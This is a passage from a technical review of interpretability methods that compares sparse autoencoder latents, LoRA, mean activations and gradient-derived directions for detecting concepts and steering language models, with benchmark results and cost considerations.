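Output-centred descriptions can even help to activate "dead" latents, which are those that no text in the reference corpus activated. These made up as much as 29% of some Gemma dictionaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts from the output-centred descriptions and tokens, and activated 62% of the dead latents they tried in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. It was therefore wrong to infer from the corpus that these latents did nothing, but they may rarely matter in ordinary text, since most of the successful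 prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker.

Perturbation thus reduces the dependence of labels on the corpus. It can't add a latent for a concept that the dictionary lacks.

### Can SAEs beat the simple baselines?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make the strongest recent case for steering with SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*, claiming in the subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They selected latents from the existing Gemma Scope dictionaries and relabelled them with tags, such as "baseball", that users of the Stack Exchange question-and-answer websites had given to their posts.

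For each pair of latent and tag, Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts and latents with an output score of at least 0.001, then selected the 50 best pairs from each of 11 forums. Like AxBench, they set the steering strength separately for each concept, but they used about 15 instructions to do so instead of five.

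Several forums gave latents that steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, and therefore much better than the difference of means. With the dinosaur latent amplified, the model suggested "Dino Academy" when asked to name a channel about graduate school applications. With the alcohol latent, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the reader to drink responsibly. With the China latent, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero overall because it did not follow the instruction.

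Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the gain seems to come from matching latents to tags. This is surprising because the matching depends only on what activates a latent, which Arad and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of steering. One possible reason is that a latent active through much of a post is more likely to represent the post's topic than a single word in it.

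The title overstates the results. Prompting still did better, and its score also rose with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the concepts for which they had found the clearest latents, not AxBench's 500, so the result doesn't show how often a dictionary has a good latent for a concept that someone else chooses. The method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

The LoRA baseline has improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, up from 0.64 originally. A method that only matches LoRA's 2025 score therefore no longer matches fine-tuning.

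### Activations for detection, gradients for steering

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, September 2026) tested whether the split between detecting a concept and changing behaviour comes from the kind of signal used to find a direction. For a concept such as gender, it used sentences in which the next word could be "he" or "she" and compared three signals: the activations once the word is in place, the gradient with respect to the activation just before the word, and the gradient with respect to the weights.

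Apart from its sign, the difference between the activation gradients for the two words in context $x$ is

$$\mathbf{g} = \nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\left[\log p(\text{she} \mid x) - \log p(\text{he} \mid x)\right].$$

The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is the direction in which a small push increases the odds of "she" over "he" most quickly. Like MELBO, it measures a response to perturbation, but only for two words that the researcher has chosen. It is close to the difference between the two words' J-lens vectors, but it comes from sentences about the task rather than from general text.

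Drechsel and Herbold turned each signal into a direction in two ways, by averaging the differences and by training a small network with a single latent. This gave six methods, which they compared with pretrained SAEs on 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Their detection score is the lowest of several measures, so a direction scores well only if it distinguishes the concept both from neutral text and from rival concepts. The intervention score is the average change in the target word's probability when they push the model toward and away from the concept. They allowed only pushes that left the model's general predictions nearly intact.

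Averaged activations detected concepts best, and averaged weight gradients changed behaviour best. Much of the weight gradients' advantage did not require changing weights, since averaged activation gradients had about twice the effect of averaged activations. SAE latents had the smallest effect, changing the target's probability by 0.05 on average.

The table shows some of the results for Qwen-3.5-2B, including those of a linear probe. Each cell gives the detection score and then the intervention score, both multiplied by 100. The lookup task is to complete lines like "key5 = white; k20 = green; key5 =". The last column is the average over the eight tasks that have reported results for every method.

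| Direction | "He" or "she" | Country of a city | Lookup | Missing name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100 / 0.9 | 100 / 0.3 | 100 / 4.4 | 100 / 0.5 | 98.9 / 0.9 |
| Mean activations | 100 / 2.0 | 100 / 8.0 | 99.8 / 12.1 | 100 / 19.8 | 95.9 / 5.7 |
| Mean activation gradients | 88.7 / 23.4 | 82.0 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 32.3 | 99.0 / 40.0 | 87.0 / 16.8 |
| Mean weight gradients | 100 / 12.8 | 96.1 / 21.3 | 95.3 / 39.0 | 99.5 / 49.0 | 93.4 / 17.4 |
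| SAE latent | 97.9 / 20.1 | 80.4 / 5.0 | 100 / 0.8 | 99.9 / 4.2 | 83.4 / 4.8 |

In this model, the probe was the best detector, but pushing activations along its direction had almost no effect on behaviour. The ranking of methods depends on the concept and the model, however. The SAE latent for gender had ten times the effect of the mean activations, and in Mistral-7B the probe's effect on the country task was 43.0, more than twice that of the mean activations.

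The gradient methods have a built-in advantage because the intervention score measures the probability of the same word the gradient is meant to promote. Drechsel and Herbold did not test longer answers, where a direction that promotes one word might work less well. They also chose layers by detection performance, even for the intervention test. When every method had to use all layers at once, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over activations, though weight gradients remained ahead.

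Timing may explain part of the difference. The activations for "he" and "she" differ only once the word is in the text, but a push has to act before the model predicts the word. One can test this explanation with SAEs by selecting a latent from the activations just before the word. Selecting latents this way raised the average effect from 0.050 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods, so timing does not seem to be the whole explanation.

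Detecting a concept and changing behaviour favour different signals, so one could use a separate direction for each. Drechsel and Herbold tried this with a small network that reads activations and steers with weight gradients. It generally did better than the networks that used a single signal, but not consistently better than simple averages.

### Cost and coverage

An SAE needs a large training run for each layer of each model, but people can then reuse it. Anyone can download the Gemma Scope dictionaries, for example. One pass through an encoder measures every latent on a new text, so an SAE is well suited to monitoring many concepts across many conversations. However, Drechsel and Herbold needed substantial time to select latents for a single concept in Llama-3.1-8B, because they had to search the dictionaries for all layers.

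If the concepts are known in advance, learning a direction for each is cheaper than sparse dictionary learning. In AxBench, each training example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than a cent. Researchers can also add a concept later without retraining the directions for the others. But this approach can't find concepts that researchers haven't already named.

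MELBO and DCTs can find vectors that change behaviour without a large training run. They have to be run again for each new prompt or small set of prompts, and most of the work is generating and reading the outputs. They also don't show when ordinary text activates the vectors, and a vector selected for its effect on behaviour may not detect a concept well.

A dictionary covers many concepts but tends to miss rare ones, while a perturbation search finds only those that have a large effect on how the model processes the chosen prompt. The search probably takes less compute for an auditor with a few high-stakes prompts, but a dictionary takes less compute per use the more often people use it.

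No published study seems to have compared MELBO or DCTs directly with SAEs on detection or steering. Neither AxBench nor Drechsel and Herbold tested MELBO or DCTs. Ayyub and Strand compared MELBO with contrastive vectors. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared MELBO's exponents with those of SAE latents, but these exponents don't measure detection or steering.

AxBench would need some changes to include MELBO, because the benchmark requires a vector for a named concept and MELBO finds vectors without a target concept. For a fair steering test, researchers could use MELBO to learn several hundred vectors from prompts about the concept, then use the same labelled examples to choose the best vector and the best SAE latent. To compare how well the methods discover behaviours, researchers could plant varied behaviours in a model and count how many each method reveals with the same computing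 time and amount of output to read.
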